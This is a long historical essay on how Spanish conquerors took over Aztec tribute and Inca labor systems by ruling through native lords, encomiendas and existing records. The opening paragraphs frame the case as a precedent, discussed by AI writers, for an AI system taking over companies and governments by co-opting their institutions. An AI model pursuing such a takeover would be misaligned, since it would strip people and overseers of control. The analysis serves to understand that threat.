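# How Spain took over Aztec tribute and Inca labor, and what the case suggests about AI and human institutions

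## The Spanish conquests and the problem of ruling afterwards

Between 1519 and 1572 Spain conquered the two largest states in the Americas. The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities, led by Tenochtitlan (now Mexico City), that drew tribute from much of central and southern Mexico. The Inca empire ran along the Andes from what is now southern Colombia to central Chile, with its capital at Cuzco. Together they held many millions of people. In the decisive years, the Spaniards who overthrew them numbered a few hundred at a time. Within a generation those Spaniards and their king were living on native tribute and labor, much of which native lords continued to collect for them.

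Since 2020, writers on artificial intelligence have also discussed the case. Some, Daniel Kokotajlo among the first, read it as a precedent for a small group taking over a large society by using that society's own institutions and divisions. They ask whether an AI system could take over companies and governments in the same way. The comparison depends on what the Spaniards took over and how they used it.

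| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1492 | Columbus reaches the Caribbean; Granada, the last Muslim kingdom in Iberia, surrenders |
| 1497 | Spaniards introduce the encomienda on the island of Hispaniola |
| 1519 | Hernán Cortés lands in Mexico |
| 1521 | Tenochtitlan falls on 13 August |
| 1532 | Francisco Pizarro seizes the Inca ruler Atahualpa on 16 November |
| 1542 | The Crown's New Laws ban native slavery and the inheritance of encomiendas |
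| 1572 | Spanish troops take Vilcabamba, the last Inca refuge |

The Spaniards had help in both conquests. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never subdued. He fled Tenochtitlan in 1520 when its people rose against him, then returned the next year, after smallpox had swept the city, and besieged it for seventy-five days. In *Letters of Cortes*, he counts about 900 Spaniards and more than 150,000 native allies at the end. The second figure can only be a guess, but the proportion explains why the historian Matthew Restall sees the war as in many respects a civil war between natives, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. Pizarro reached Peru as Atahualpa was winning a war against his brother Huascar. At Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards, the number given in Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, ambushed Atahualpa and massacred his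 guards. In *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, Covey (2019) calls this the betrayal of a negotiation rather than a battle, since Atahualpa came with an unarmed bodyguard to meet men who had offered to fight for him. The Spaniards took a roomful of gold and two of silver as ransom, executed him anyway, and chose another Inca prince to rule in his place. A rival Inca court held out at Vilcabamba for decades.

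### What the victors lacked

The Spaniards' first problem was a shortage of men. Knight (2002), in *Mexico*, estimates that the Aztecs dominated a million and a half people in the Valley of Mexico and as many as twenty million in the provinces. Estimates for this period vary enormously and twenty million is high, but an army of 900 would have had the same difficulty ruling a quarter as many. In Peru the small number was partly planned. In 1529 Charles V approved colonization by only 250 Spaniards, expecting, according to Covey, that it would be easy to establish towns and missions in such a developed civilization.

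Hardly any of these men could speak to the people they meant to rule. Cortés at first needed two interpreters, one to translate Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, into Maya and another to translate the Maya into Spanish. The Spaniards also did not know which town owed what to whom. The Aztec state's tribute rolls, which listed places and amounts, helped with this, and Knight notes that seizing them was one of Cortés's first acts. But to collect the goods, the Spaniards still needed someone whom the people in those places obeyed.

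The conquistadors drew no wages. Financial History (2016) quotes Restall, who calls them "armed entrepreneurs", and the writer Kim MacQuarrie, who describes their expeditions as companies with notarized contracts and partners who were in effect shareholders. The loot of Tenochtitlan disappointed them. Cortés and the royal officials melted down 130,000 castellanos of gold (a castellano was about 4.6 grams). A fifth went to the king, and an even split of the rest among 900 men would have given each about 115 castellanos, but the actual split was uneven. Soldiers scrawled complaints on the whitewashed walls of Cortés's quarters, and according to Knight, he wrote back that "a blank wall is the paper of fools".

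The Crown could not pay the men either, and it could barely command them. *Forced Labor in Colonial Spanish America* (Abad and Maurer, 2021) describes a government with three conflicting needs. It had to reward the private expeditions that conquered for it, secure the labor without which the new territories would yield no revenue, and stop the settlers from growing strong enough to defy it. Granting native labor to a conquistador served the first two needs but made the third harder to meet.

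The Crown's hold was weak in the first months, as Cristóbal de Tapia's visit showed. Tapia, a royal inspector, landed at Veracruz in 1521 with papers making him governor. Cortés's delegates received the papers with due submission, appealed to the king against carrying them out, and made Tapia get back on his ship. Cortés reported all this to Charles V as a service to the Crown.

### The encomienda

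The soldiers eventually received encomiendas, a name that comes from the Spanish verb for "to entrust". Each encomienda gave a Spaniard, the encomendero, the tribute and at first the labor of a named native community. In return he was supposed to protect the community and see to its conversion to Christianity. He received no title to its land. Its members were not legally slaves and stayed in their own towns. Knight likens them to Russian serfs who owed labor to a nobility that served the tsar. The encomendero could not pass the grant to his children without the Crown's consent, a limit meant to keep him dependent on the Crown. According to one contemporary whom Knight cites, this limit also led encomenderos to treat the natives as borrowed goods, to be used to the full while they had them.

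The model came from the Reconquista, the centuries of war in which Christian kingdoms took Iberia from its Muslim rulers. As Abad and Maurer describe it, monarchs temporarily granted territory to the leaders of the military orders, the brotherhoods of knights who led much of the fighting. Each leader governed and defended his territory and kept a share of the revenue due to the Crown. In newly occupied areas he could also collect tribute from non-Christians in goods, cash or labor. The grant formally ended when he died, but kings who were constantly at war usually let his heirs keep it. So Spaniards arrived in the Americas used to the idea that a king short of money could pay for a conquest with a claim on the conquered, and that a family could make a temporary claim last. The American grants, however, assigned people rather than territory.

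Spaniards first tried the encomienda on Hispaniola, now Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Abad and Maurer date its formal introduction to 1497; other accounts credit Nicolás de Ovando, who governed from 1502. Ovando forced the natives to work in the gold mines, and the National Humanities Center notes that this sped up a population decline already under way. Clergy protested, of whom Bartolomé de las Casas later became the most famous, and in 1512 the Crown issued the Laws of Burgos, which kept the encomienda but limited its holders' rights and spelled out their duties. Settlers still treated the natives as slaves in all but name. Estimates of the island's population in 1492 run from 100,000 to a million, and by 1514 about 32,000 people were left.

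Historians still disagree about how much of the decline was caused by disease and how much by forced labor. Abad and Maurer call the outcome genocide. It is hard to blame smallpox for the collapse because the first well-documented epidemic on the island came only in 1518, after most of the decline. Other infections may have arrived earlier.

Cortés had lived on Hispaniola and knew what had happened there. In May 1522, nine months after the fall of Tenochtitlan, he told Charles V that the people of Mexico were more capable than those of the islands and that it seemed wrong to make them serve Spaniards in the same way. He suggested that royal revenues might support the conquerors instead. But he also cited his men's war debts, the king's expenses, the slowness of royal decisions, and the demands of officials and soldiers. He wrote that he had been "almost forced" to distribute the chiefs and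 natives among the Spaniards.

Cortés had reason to sound reluctant, since he was reporting something he had done without permission, and he went on to hold the largest encomienda grants in Mexico. Knight nonetheless takes the early scruples as real, and so do Abad and Maurer. In the letter, Cortés wrote of allotting "chiefs and natives", so each Spaniard acquired a community along with the lords already in charge of it.

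That may be why the mainland did not simply repeat Hispaniola. Abad and Maurer hold that the encomienda took hold relatively smoothly in Mexico and Peru partly because it resembled the tribute and labor duties that people already owed. Hispaniola also had chiefs (the word "cacique", which Spaniards later used for native lords everywhere, comes from the Caribbean), but it had no imperial system for moving goods from hundreds of towns to one center. The pattern of conquest within Mexico is consistent with this. In Knight's account, the centralized peoples came most fully under Spanish rule and became the most profitable subjects, while scattered peoples in the north and the Maya south resisted with more success. The last Maya kingdom did not fall until 1697.

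The comparison is imperfect because the centralized regions were also the most densely settled. Knight adds that Spaniards saw little point in fighting for remote places until somebody found precious metals there. Northern Mexico offers a partial check, because Spaniards found silver near Zacatecas in 1546, in a district with almost no settled population and so no lords to send workers. Abad and Maurer report that the colonial government tried several times to introduce forced labor in the northern mines and failed. Free labor came to dominate there. The incentive of silver was therefore not enough to produce a labor draft.

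### Indirect and direct rule

Suppose a conqueror wants a hundred sacks of maize a year from a valley of twenty villages. Under indirect rule, he tells the valley's hereditary lord to deliver a hundred sacks and lets him decide how to collect them. This costs almost nothing and takes one interpreter, but the conqueror never learns how much the valley could yield, and he will not notice if the lord collects a hundred and twenty sacks and keeps the difference. Under direct rule, he dismisses the lord, counts the households, and sends salaried collectors who answer to him. He may then get all hundred and twenty sacks, but he has to pay the collectors and deal with any revolt himself.

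Most real arrangements fall between these, so *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) treats the distinction as a matter of how much authority the stronger party delegates to the weaker.

Historians use "indirect rule" for two layers of intermediaries in colonial Mexico, one above the other. Garfias and Sellars, in *From Conquest to Centralization*, apply it to the encomienda because the encomendero stood between the king and the community. He knew the district, helped put down revolts and collected the taxes, which let the Crown govern with a minimal administration, but he also kept a good part of the revenue and became a political threat. Knight also applies the term to the caciques, who stood between all Spaniards and the commoners. In 1545 a Spaniard reported that the king's authority scarcely reached 20 leagues (about 100 kilometers) outside Mexico City, where natives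 answered to encomenderos and caciques.

The Crown could replace an encomendero with a corregidor, a salaried district official, and leave the cacique below him in place. This brought the king closer to direct rule but might change little for a farmer delivering maize.

*On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo, suggests that indirect rule is a stopgap for rulers who lack information or legitimacy. The armed group there began by taxing through the chief, who worked to make the group acceptable to villagers. Over time the group collected more of the taxes itself and took over the administration of justice. The Spaniards of the 1520s lacked both information and legitimacy, but they needed more than knowledge of the country to rule it directly. Garfias and Sellars point out that removing the encomenderos also meant paying for an administration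 and policing the territory without them. As long as revolt remained likely, the Crown preferred to put up with the encomenderos.

### Keeping, repurposing or replacing an institution

A conqueror who rules through a native lord can still keep, repurpose or replace the institutions that lord runs. He can keep an institution as it is, with the same people doing the same work under the same rules for a new recipient at the top. He can keep its form (the name, the officers and the way of calling people up) but use it for a new purpose. Or he can abolish it and set up something else.

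The Spaniards did all of these things. They let many native communities keep their lands and lords as long as they paid tribute and obeyed. They eliminated the Aztec priesthood and installed their own clergy. The Inca labor draft is the clearest example of an old institution given a new purpose. Under the Incas it had mostly meant work close to home, but in 1573 the viceroy Francisco de Toledo began using it to send a seventh of the adult men of subject communities to the mines, often far away, for a year.

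Abad and Maurer instead classify colonial labor institutions by origin, as Iberian, native, or African slavery. By that measure the encomienda was Iberian, though a Mexican farmer could see it as the old tribute owed to a new master. Both views are right because the Spaniards placed an Iberian grant on top of a native system for collecting tribute. Whether they kept or replaced what they found therefore has to be judged separately for the grant and the collection system.

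The question also has to be asked at more than one date. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* opens with the British House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary aristocrats that the early Labour Party wanted to eliminate. Governments never abolished it, but they cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and later removed most of the hereditary ones, and it ended up as a defender of civil liberties. Anyone looking at a single year would have seen an old institution carrying on. Tribute under the first encomenderos could look just as unchanged. A town might hand over maize and cloth in 1525 much as it had in 1518, through the same lord, and it was easy to miss at first that the encomendero now decided how much.

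## How the Aztec and Inca states raised goods and labor before the conquest

In 1518 a farmer in central Mexico owed work to the lord of his own town. If the Aztecs had conquered the town, he also owed goods to the empire. The two debts had different names and often different collectors. The fall of Tenochtitlan removed the empire that received the goods and most of the officials who handled them, but the work owed to local lords could continue much as before. In the Andes the Inca state was more involved in local life, but there too a hereditary lord acted as an intermediary between households and the capital.

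### The altepetl and its wards

Central Mexico was divided into small states, each called an altepetl. Berdan (2017) writes in *Late Postclassic Mesoamerican Trade Networks and Imperial Expansion* that an altepetl had a legitimate dynasty, control over local land and labor, a founding legend, a patron god with a temple, and at least a sense of being independent. A hereditary ruler, the tlatoani, headed each state. Such states had existed since about 1200, and they constantly fought and allied with one another.

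Texcoco, on the eastern side of the Valley of Mexico, was one of the empire's three allied capitals. Its king had authority over fourteen other cities, each with its own tlatoani. Hicks, in *Tetzcoco in the early 16th century* (1982), estimates that the city covered just under 80 square kilometers and held somewhat over 100,000 people. Outside a dense zone around the palaces, most residents lived in small clusters of houses among the fields.

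Everyone in Aztec society had a tequitl, or set task. In theory even the king had one, which was to rule. If the king granted him the right, a noble could control land and command the commoners on it, and he set their tequitl. This was basically labor: they farmed his fields, served in his house, or made things for him if they had a craft. In return he gave them land to live on. Nahuatl had another word, tlacalaquilli, for dues in goods, which conquered states more often owed their conquerors. But lords sometimes asked their commoners for goods, and kings sometimes demanded labor from conquered people.

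Commoners gave their service as members of a ward or hamlet, often called a calpolli. Hicks argues that in Texcoco these wards were basically groups with a shared tribute obligation, fairly recent and perhaps short-lived, which the lords had created to suit themselves. Many earlier scholars had seen them as the remains of self-governing kin groups that the state had gradually brought under control. If Hicks is right, anyone who replaced the lord would inherit an organization built to deliver labor. But Texcoco was a royal capital whose king had laid it out anew after 1431, and wards in older or more remote towns may have been established longer.

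The ruler drafted commoners for public works through a system called coatequitl. According to *Who built the temples and palace at Calixtlahuaca?* (Smith 2009), each commoner household owed a certain number of days of labor a year. People worked in squads of twenty, each under an overseer, and several squads could form a group of 100 or 200 under another overseer. One painted manuscript shows 400 laborers in twenty squads facing their overseer in front of a public building. Smith places the system between two popular pictures of temple building, one of slave gangs and the other of believers who worked gladly.

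Officials called calpixque (singular calpixqui) linked the nobles to the commoners. The Spaniards translated the word as "mayordomos", or stewards. A local calpixqui guarded the stored goods and supervised the work, and was usually a commoner himself. People on duty at the Texcoco palace ate from the royal kitchens.

### What one province owed the empire

The Aztec empire began around 1430, when the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, allied with Texcoco and Tlacopan. Over the next ninety years, the three cities defeated more than 300 city-states. Berdan writes that a defeated ruler, or tlatoani, usually kept his position as long as he delivered the required tribute, did not rebel, and sent troops or other help when asked.

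The best evidence of what the provinces owed comes from two painted books. The Matrícula de Tributos shows towns and the goods due from them. The Codex Mendoza, which native painters made in Mexico City about twenty years after the conquest, contains much of the same information, and a Spanish commentator explained its pictures. Its tribute pages cover 38 provinces.

One of these was Cuauhnahuac, now Cuernavaca, across the mountains south of the Valley of Mexico. The province had sixteen towns. In the Spanish commentary, which Orozco y Berra, in *Códice Mendozino*, reprinted with its spelling mistakes intact, every town had a Mexica calpixqui, and over all of them stood a governor, a leading man from Tenochtitlan. They collected the tribute, gave justice and watched for rebellion. The province owed the following:

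| Goods | Each delivery | Deliveries a year | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloaks of twisted thread | 1,200 loads | 2 | 2,400 loads |
| Richly worked small cloaks, worn by lords | 1,200 loads | 2 | 2,400 loads |
| White small cloaks | 800 loads | 2 | 1,600 loads |
| Loincloths | 400 loads | 2 | 800 loads |
| Women's tunics and skirts | 400 loads | 2 | 800 loads |
| Native paper | 8,000 sheets | 2 | 16,000 sheets |
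| Gourd bowls | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| Feathered warrior suits | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Feathered shields | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Wooden bins of maize, beans, chia and amaranth | 4, one of each crop | 1 | 4 |

Two of these figures differ from the commentary, which gives 200 loads of white cloaks and only four shields. The list of pictures has two entries for white cloaks, where each entry for the other cloth stands for 400 loads, and it has eight shields to go with the eight suits. The commentator evidently made mistakes, and such mistakes mattered once Spaniards had to rely on someone else to read the pictures.

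Cuauhnahuac sent either 8,000 or 160,000 pieces of cloth a year, depending on whether the cloth symbols counted single pieces or loads of twenty. Scholars disagree on which is right. Archaeology's *Aztec Itemized Returns* (2021) puts one province's contribution at 128,000 textiles, which appears to assume loads of twenty.

Each grain bin held 5,000 fanegas, according to the commentary. A fanega was about 55 liters, so a full bin of maize weighed roughly 200 tons. Central Mexico had no pack animals, and a porter usually carried about 23 kilograms. Moving the maize from one bin to Tenochtitlan would have taken more than 8,000 porter trips over the mountains. Cloth and feathers were much easier to move, and distant provinces owed mostly such goods.

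It is hard to know how tribute affected a family in Cuauhnahuac. Smith and Cynthia Heath-Smith dug at two rural sites southwest of the modern city, and in Scientific American he rejects the idea that tribute dominated peasants' lives there. Berdan mentions that Smith found small quantities of painted bowls and jadeite jewelry even in humble houses in the region. Families who could buy such things in the market were not handing over everything they produced, but we can't tell from these finds how many days a year the women spent weaving cloth for Tenochtitlan.

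The destination of the goods is also less certain than the table suggests. In the Codex Mendoza, Cuauhnahuac's goods go to the lords of Mexico. But Hicks cites the historian Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of Texcoco's kings, who wrote that they went to the storehouses of the Texcoco palace. The allies divided some of what they took, and each city's chroniclers had reason to claim the larger share for their own city.

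### Separate channels for lords and for goods

The commentary on Cuauhnahuac gives the local tlatoani no part in collecting the tribute. Hicks thinks the empire worked this way, and argues in *Subject States and Tribute Provinces* (1992) that the Aztecs ran two hierarchies side by side.

Subject rulers dealt with the Aztec emperor as junior colleagues. They brought him what both sides called gifts and received gifts in return. Marriage and feasts strengthened these ties. Rulers had many wives and many children, whom they could marry into provincial dynasties. In 1487, for example, the emperor Ahuitzotl invited both friends and enemies to the dedication of the Great Temple in Tenochtitlan.

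Commoners sent their tribute through the second hierarchy, from local calpixque to the province's head calpixqui and then to the imperial storehouses. The emperor could therefore treat a tlatoani as an ally while taking heavy tribute from the tlatoani's people. In the northern Valley of Mexico, the boundaries of the tribute provinces did not match those of the subject states, and Hicks thinks this overlap helped hold the core of the empire together.

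It is less clear how separate the channels were in practice. Hicks's earlier work on Texcoco describes imperial calpixque overseeing the collection of tribute from the nobles of conquered states, which suggests that the nobles handled it first. Berdan writes that a ruler's survival depended on meeting his tribute obligations. The OER Project, a teaching site, describes the calpixque as supervisors of conquered kings. Imperial officials probably set the amount of tribute and took delivery, while the local lord's people gathered it, because they knew who lived in which house.

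The Aztec empire did not leave every ruler in place. The Codex Mendoza lists governors from Mexico at Oztoma and Xoconochco, among other places, and the commentary says their duties were to secure the tribute and prevent revolt. Tlatelolco, next to Tenochtitlan, became a tributary after its lord, Moquihuix, lost a war and threw himself from a temple. Other states, on dangerous frontiers or important roads, were too much trouble to conquer. They gave "gifts" or fed an Aztec garrison, and remained outside the tribute provinces.

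Hicks reports that the tribute provinces disappeared after 1522, when Cortés seized the lands and estates that native lords held outside their own towns. The provinces were only groups of communities that paid tribute to the empire, so they had no other purpose. An altepetl had its own ruler, land, temple and history, and did not depend on Tenochtitlan for them.

### Painted records

Aztec scribes counted in base twenty. According to the encyclopedia article *Matrícula de Tributos*, a white flag stood for 20, a feather for 400 and a pouch for 8,000. A scribe painted the goods, attached the signs, and put the names of the towns around them. Someone who knew the system could read the page whatever language they spoke.

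The same article reports that four documents, including the Matrícula and Codex Mendoza, list similar tribute amounts for the province of Tlapa, in the mountains of present-day Guerrero. It takes this as proof that the Matrícula is accurate for the whole empire, but one province is not enough to prove that. One of the four, however, the Codex Azoyú 2, comes from Tlapa itself. *Códice Humboldt Fragmento 1 (Ms. amer. 2) y Códice Azoyú 2 (reverso)* (Gutiérrez Mendoza, Brito Guadarrama and König 2009) joins its reverse to a fragment now in Berlin. Both are parts of a document that had at least 52 painted pages and was up to 15.5 meters long, about a third of which is still missing. It shows the province's payments to the three capitals after Ahuitzotl's armies conquered the local kingdom in 1486.

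A subject province had its own record of what it had paid, so it could argue with a collector about the amount. Nardi (2019), in *The Mexica Empire and the Province of Tlapa*, compares records and chronicles from both sides and concludes that tribute directed and maintained Tlapa's subordination.

The Matrícula may differ from the document that Cortés's men could have picked up in 1521. In *The Matrícula de Tributos* (2021), Gómez Tejada examines its painting styles and later alterations and suggests that someone assembled it from several related documents. Some pages may date from the eve of the Spanish invasion and others from as late as the 1560s. He also raises the possibility that it is the last survivor of a larger group. If he is right, the Matrícula would be weaker evidence for any single year before the conquest, but it would also suggest that people went on making and using such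 records.

### Tribute or tax

The Spaniards used one word, *tributo*, for both what commoners paid their lords and what provinces paid the empire, and historians writing in English have mostly used "tribute". Smith thinks most of what the Aztecs collected was tax rather than tribute, because the payments were regular, specified, organized and recorded. "Tribute is booty," he told *Archaeology*, comparing it to what a pirate takes. He counts at least eleven kinds of tax at the imperial and city-state levels.

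Cuauhnahuac easily meets his test, since its people knew the amounts and the months, the collectors had fixed posts, and the capital had a painted list. Smith's chapter *The Aztec Empire* (2015) compares the Aztecs with a sequence historians use for Europe, in which states move from tribute to living off the ruler's own estates (a "domain state"), then to general taxation, and finally to a full fiscal state. The Aztecs' size and complexity would place them among the domain states, but their taxes were more like those of the next stage and included payments in money, chiefly cacao beans and cotton cloth.

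The case for calling the payments taxes is weakest on what the provinces got in return. Smith himself compares the empire to a mafia protection racket and says the average person got almost nothing back from imperial taxes. When a province rebelled, the Aztecs usually crushed the revolt and raised the province's dues. Berdan, who has worked with Smith for decades, still calls the payments tribute and stresses that delivering them was also a public act of submission. The two positions are closer than the words "tax" and "tribute" suggest, because payments imposed by conquest can still arrive on a regular schedule.

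The tribute schedule was the important part for a later conqueror. In Cuauhnahuac he could find out how many cloaks were due every six months and which towns owed them, and the weavers would already be working on the next delivery. A raider who took over from another raider would get only what was left in the houses. A Spanish official noticed the same advantage in 1532, writing that the natives understood paying taxes so well that he expected them to pay in gold and silver before long.

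Smith also thinks local dues were a heavier burden on ordinary people than imperial ones, though local dues at least paid for canals and dams. If he is right, most of the wealth collected in dues never went through Tenochtitlan. The imperial rolls would have shown a Spaniard only the smaller part of what a town could produce for him, and he would have needed the tlatoani to get the rest.

### Households, kin groups and lords in the Andes

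The Inca empire collected mainly labor. Households worked the state's fields, tended its herds, or wove cloth with wool from its stores, and in principle owed nothing from their own harvests. The Spaniards learned about this from testimony, much of it from Andean lords who consulted their knotted cords, since the Incas had no alphabetic writing.

The basic group above the household was the ayllu, whose members claimed a common ancestor and held land together. An ayllu might have potato fields high on a mountain, maize further down, and a few families living days away to grow coca or tend a salt spring. The anthropologist John Murra compared these scattered holdings to an archipelago. They let people get the products of several climates without depending on a market, which is one reason labor was worth more to an Andean ruler than a claim on any single crop.

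Within the ayllu, families plowed fields and roofed houses for one another and kept track of whose turn was next. They also worked for their hereditary lord, the kuraka, planting his fields, herding his animals and weaving his cloth. He allotted land, settled disputes and led them in war, and he had to give them food and maize beer when he called them to work. Many kurakas answered to a greater kuraka, and while some ruled only one side of a valley, others ruled tens of thousands of people.

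The Incas extended this existing arrangement. After a conquest, they set aside some land for the state and some for the Sun, the chief god of the imperial religion, and left the rest to the communities. The communities worked all the land. The labor they owed the state in turns was called the mit'a, from the Quechua word for "turn".

### Counting by tens

Inca officials divided the work by grouping households into units of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. A foreman supervised each unit of ten, kurakas usually headed the units of a hundred and above, and an Inca noble governed the province. The units were neater in the knotted-string records than in practice. Real communities seldom divided into exact hundreds, and officials adjusted the units to fit the people more often than the reverse.

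If Inca officials in Cuzco needed 400 men from a province of 4,000 households, the governor would ask each head of a thousand for 100, and each of them would ask his heads of a hundred for ten. The heads of a hundred chose the men because they knew who had served last year and whose wife had just given birth. While a man was away, his relatives worked his fields and the state fed him, and when he came home, another man began his turn.

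The Inca kept these accounts on khipu, each a main cord with other cords hanging from it. On most surviving khipu, the knots record numbers in base ten. To write 243, a khipu keeper tied two simple knots high on a hanging cord for the hundreds, four lower down for the tens, and one long knot with three turns near the bottom for the units. An empty space meant zero. Leland Locke worked out this system in 1912. Keepers used color, position and the direction of the ply to show what they were counting, but modern researchers understand those signs much less well than the numbers.

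Khipu from Puruchuco, on the coast near Lima, suggest how local officials reported figures to their superiors. In 2005 Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine compared a group of them and found that seven formed three levels. Numbers on the lowest level added up to numbers on the middle level, which in turn added up to numbers on the top level. An official could report a total and keep the detailed records locally. Because these khipu all come from one house, they show the method but don't prove that the whole empire used it.

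In 1549 Spanish inspectors asked the lords of the Chupachu, a people of about 4,000 households near Huánuco in the central highlands, what they had owed the Inca. Their long list of assignments included 400 people to build walls in Cuzco, 400 to farm there, and 400 to weave fine cloth. Another 240 looked after llamas, 120 mined gold, and 200 served in each of the garrisons at Quito and Chachapoyas. There were also 40 potters and 40 carpenters. Forty was one household in a hundred and 400 was one in ten, so the quotas were based on a decimal count of households.

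The entries on the list add up to roughly the number of households, and many must have been permanent posts rather than short rotations. About 1,200 of the people listed worked in Cuzco or guarded distant frontiers. Most Chupachu served closer to home, but some were already making long journeys to forced work before the Spaniards arrived.

### Roads, stores and detached servants

The workers' crops and cloth filled state storehouses, which stood in long rows on hillsides where wind kept the contents cool and dry. Archaeologists have counted nearly 500 storehouses at Huánuco Pampa, an Inca administrative center in Chupachu country, and more than 2,000 in the upper Mantaro valley to the south. The stores supplied officials, people serving their labor turn, and armies, which could not have crossed the mountains in large numbers without them. They also let the state collect goods in one season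 and use them in another.

Roads connected the storehouses in a network estimated at 30,000 to 40,000 kilometers, much of it on older routes. Tambos, way stations with lodging and stores, stood about a day's walk apart. Relay runners carried messages and khipu between posts. Each community repaired its own stretch of road and supplied people for its own tambo, so the state relied on turns of labor for most of its infrastructure. The Chupachu list includes 68 people who guarded the station at Huánuco and 80 who carried loads from it.

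Some work needed permanent workers rather than people serving in rotation, and the Incas increasingly took such workers out of their communities. A yana was a servant whom the Inca or a great lord had detached from his ayllu. He no longer served in its labor turns and could not count on its fields or its help, and his position depended on his master. Many yana did humble work, but some managed estates and a few became lords themselves. When their masters lost power after 1532, they had less reason than other subjects to stay loyal, and the Spaniards soon found uses for them.

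By the early sixteenth century, the Inca state was taking much more than part-time labor from the ayllus. It moved whole groups of households to new districts as colonists, to farm, garrison a frontier, or break up a rebellious people. It took girls from the provinces and kept them in enclosed houses to weave and brew. In the Cochabamba valley, in what is now Bolivia, the emperor Huayna Capac divided the land into strips and assigned them to different peoples. Nathan Wachtel, who reconstructed the scheme from later lawsuits, counts about 14,000 workers. Some had settled there permanently and others came in turns. Most of the maize they grew went to the army.

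### What the Inca and the kuraka owed in return

Anthropologists use "reciprocity" to mean that each side owed the other something. Neighbors in an ayllu repaid a day of plowing with a day of plowing. The exchange between a kuraka and his people was less equal, but he still had duties to them, and they could work slowly or leave if he neglected those duties. When a Spanish judge in the 1560s tried to stop lords on the northern coast from giving out maize beer, they protested that without it nobody would obey them or plant their fields.

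The Inca state copied the form of village obligations. It fed people during their labor turns, gave cloth to soldiers and kurakas, and opened its stores for feasts. At Huánuco Pampa, the archaeologist Craig Morris found many broken beer jars and cooking pots in the buildings around the main square, and little sign of a permanent garrison. He concluded that the center ruled largely through hospitality. Murra was more guarded. He thought the state presented its demands in terms of village obligation, but he rejected an older view of the empire as a kind of welfare state. Most of the stores went to the army and the court, and in bad years peasants relied chiefly on one another.

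Wachtel goes further and treats reciprocity at the imperial level as largely ideology. The beer that the Inca served workers came from maize they had grown on state land, so he was returning a small part of what they had produced. He also relied on coercion. Lords' sons lived in Cuzco, where they learned Quechua and served as hostages. Many people died when the Incas put down revolts around Lake Titicaca. The Incas also forced many families to move to colonists' villages.

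The skeptics have the stronger argument about fairness. Morris's evidence addresses the narrower question of how Cuzco got men to leave home and work. Meals, feasts and gifts of cloth to their lords made the orders resemble a familiar arrangement, so Cuzco usually didn't need to send soldiers. Mexico had similar practices in the palace kitchens of Texcoco and the gifts between rulers, though ordinary people who paid imperial tribute in places like Cuauhnahuac received very little in return. A new ruler in either country who kept the labor draft but stopped the feasts would need more force, or a lord willing to supply it.

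### The older states underneath

The Aztec and Inca empires were each less than a century old when they met the Spaniards, and both had done to others much of what the Spaniards would do to them. The Mexica began as subjects of Azcapotzalco, the strongest state in the Valley of Mexico in the fourteenth century. They fought in its wars, learned how it won allies and, according to the OER Project, adopted its methods of collecting tribute. After they and their allies overthrew Azcapotzalco in 1428, they continued to collect tribute, but for themselves.

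The Mexica often had to conquer the same place more than once. The Codex Mendoza lists Cuauhnahuac among the victories of three rulers. The first, Acamapichtli, reigned in the fourteenth century, when the Mexica were still under Azcapotzalco's rule, and he is very unlikely to have governed a province across the mountains. Berdan notes that subjects tended to rebel when a ruler died or an Aztec army lost a battle, because news of weakness spread quickly.

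Wari, an earlier highland state, built roads and used khipu some five centuries before the Incas did. The Incas' largest conquest was Chimor, a kingdom on the northern coast of Peru, which they took around 1470. They moved its king and many of its metalworkers to Cuzco, their capital, and put one of the king's sons in his place. The great lords around Lake Titicaca kept their own herds and servants under Inca rule. The lord of Chincha, a coastal people, evidently kept his rank after submitting, since at Cajamarca he rode in a litter close to Atahualpa's.

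For many communities, the Spaniards were at least the third overlord. Local lords had practice in reaching terms with stronger powers and knew what those powers usually left alone. That experience could also mislead them, because neither the Mexica nor the Incas had tried to abolish the local gods, as the Spaniards would.

### Goods, labor and the layer that could stand alone

The Aztec empire mainly moved goods to its capitals, while the Inca empire moved people and often stored what they produced near where they worked. This helps explain why the Aztecs left fewer traces in their provinces than the Incas did. Smith and Berdan discuss the scarcity of Aztec remains in *Archaeology and the Aztec empire*. One explanation is that indirect rule gave the Aztecs little reason to build in the provinces. The Incas built roads, tambos (way stations) and storehouses wherever they needed labor, and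 some of these remains are still visible today.

The two systems differed less at the local level. A Mexican commoner owed his own lord mostly work, much as an Andean commoner did. A Spaniard who gained control of an altepetl therefore got a labor draft along with the cloth and maize.

The two states also differed in who kept the records. Tenochtitlan's painted lists showed what each province owed but not which households would supply it. Ward officials knew the households, and at least one province, Tlapa, had its own account. Khipu keepers served lords at many levels of the Andean system and knew far more about individual people. A Spaniard could have a tribute page explained to him once and write the meaning beside each picture, but he needed a willing keeper each time he wanted a khipu read.

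Without Tenochtitlan, the imperial tribute collectors (calpixque) had nowhere to send their cloth, but the local ruler (tlatoani) could still call out his squads of twenty. In the Andes, the kin community (ayllu) could feed itself without Cuzco, and the local lord (kuraka) could still get his fields planted. Lords whom the Incas had raised above their neighbors were less secure, since their authority had come partly from the capital. The roads and storehouses depended on Cuzco even more. Each community could mend its own stretch of road for a while, but filling the great storehouses and sending workers hundreds of kilometers required someone who could command many kurakas at once.

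## Mexico, 1521 to 1550: tribute and native lords under the encomienda

When Cortés began handing out encomiendas in 1522, each Spaniard who received one usually got a functioning town, with its outlying hamlets and its tlatoani, or hereditary ruler. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who fought under Cortés, recalled in old age that he and his companions looked through Moctezuma's tribute books to see which provinces had sent gold, cacao and cloth, and that they wanted those provinces.

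The imperial system described in the books soon collapsed. The historian Charles Gibson explains in *The Aztec Aristocracy in Colonial Mexico* (1960) that the high offices of Tenochtitlan lapsed or passed to Spaniards, and that friars replaced the native priests. Moctezuma's successors governed only the native part of the city and its nearest suburbs. Elsewhere, town rulers kept governing but no longer answered to a native capital. Their people now paid tribute to an encomendero, or to royal officials if the Crown had kept the town.

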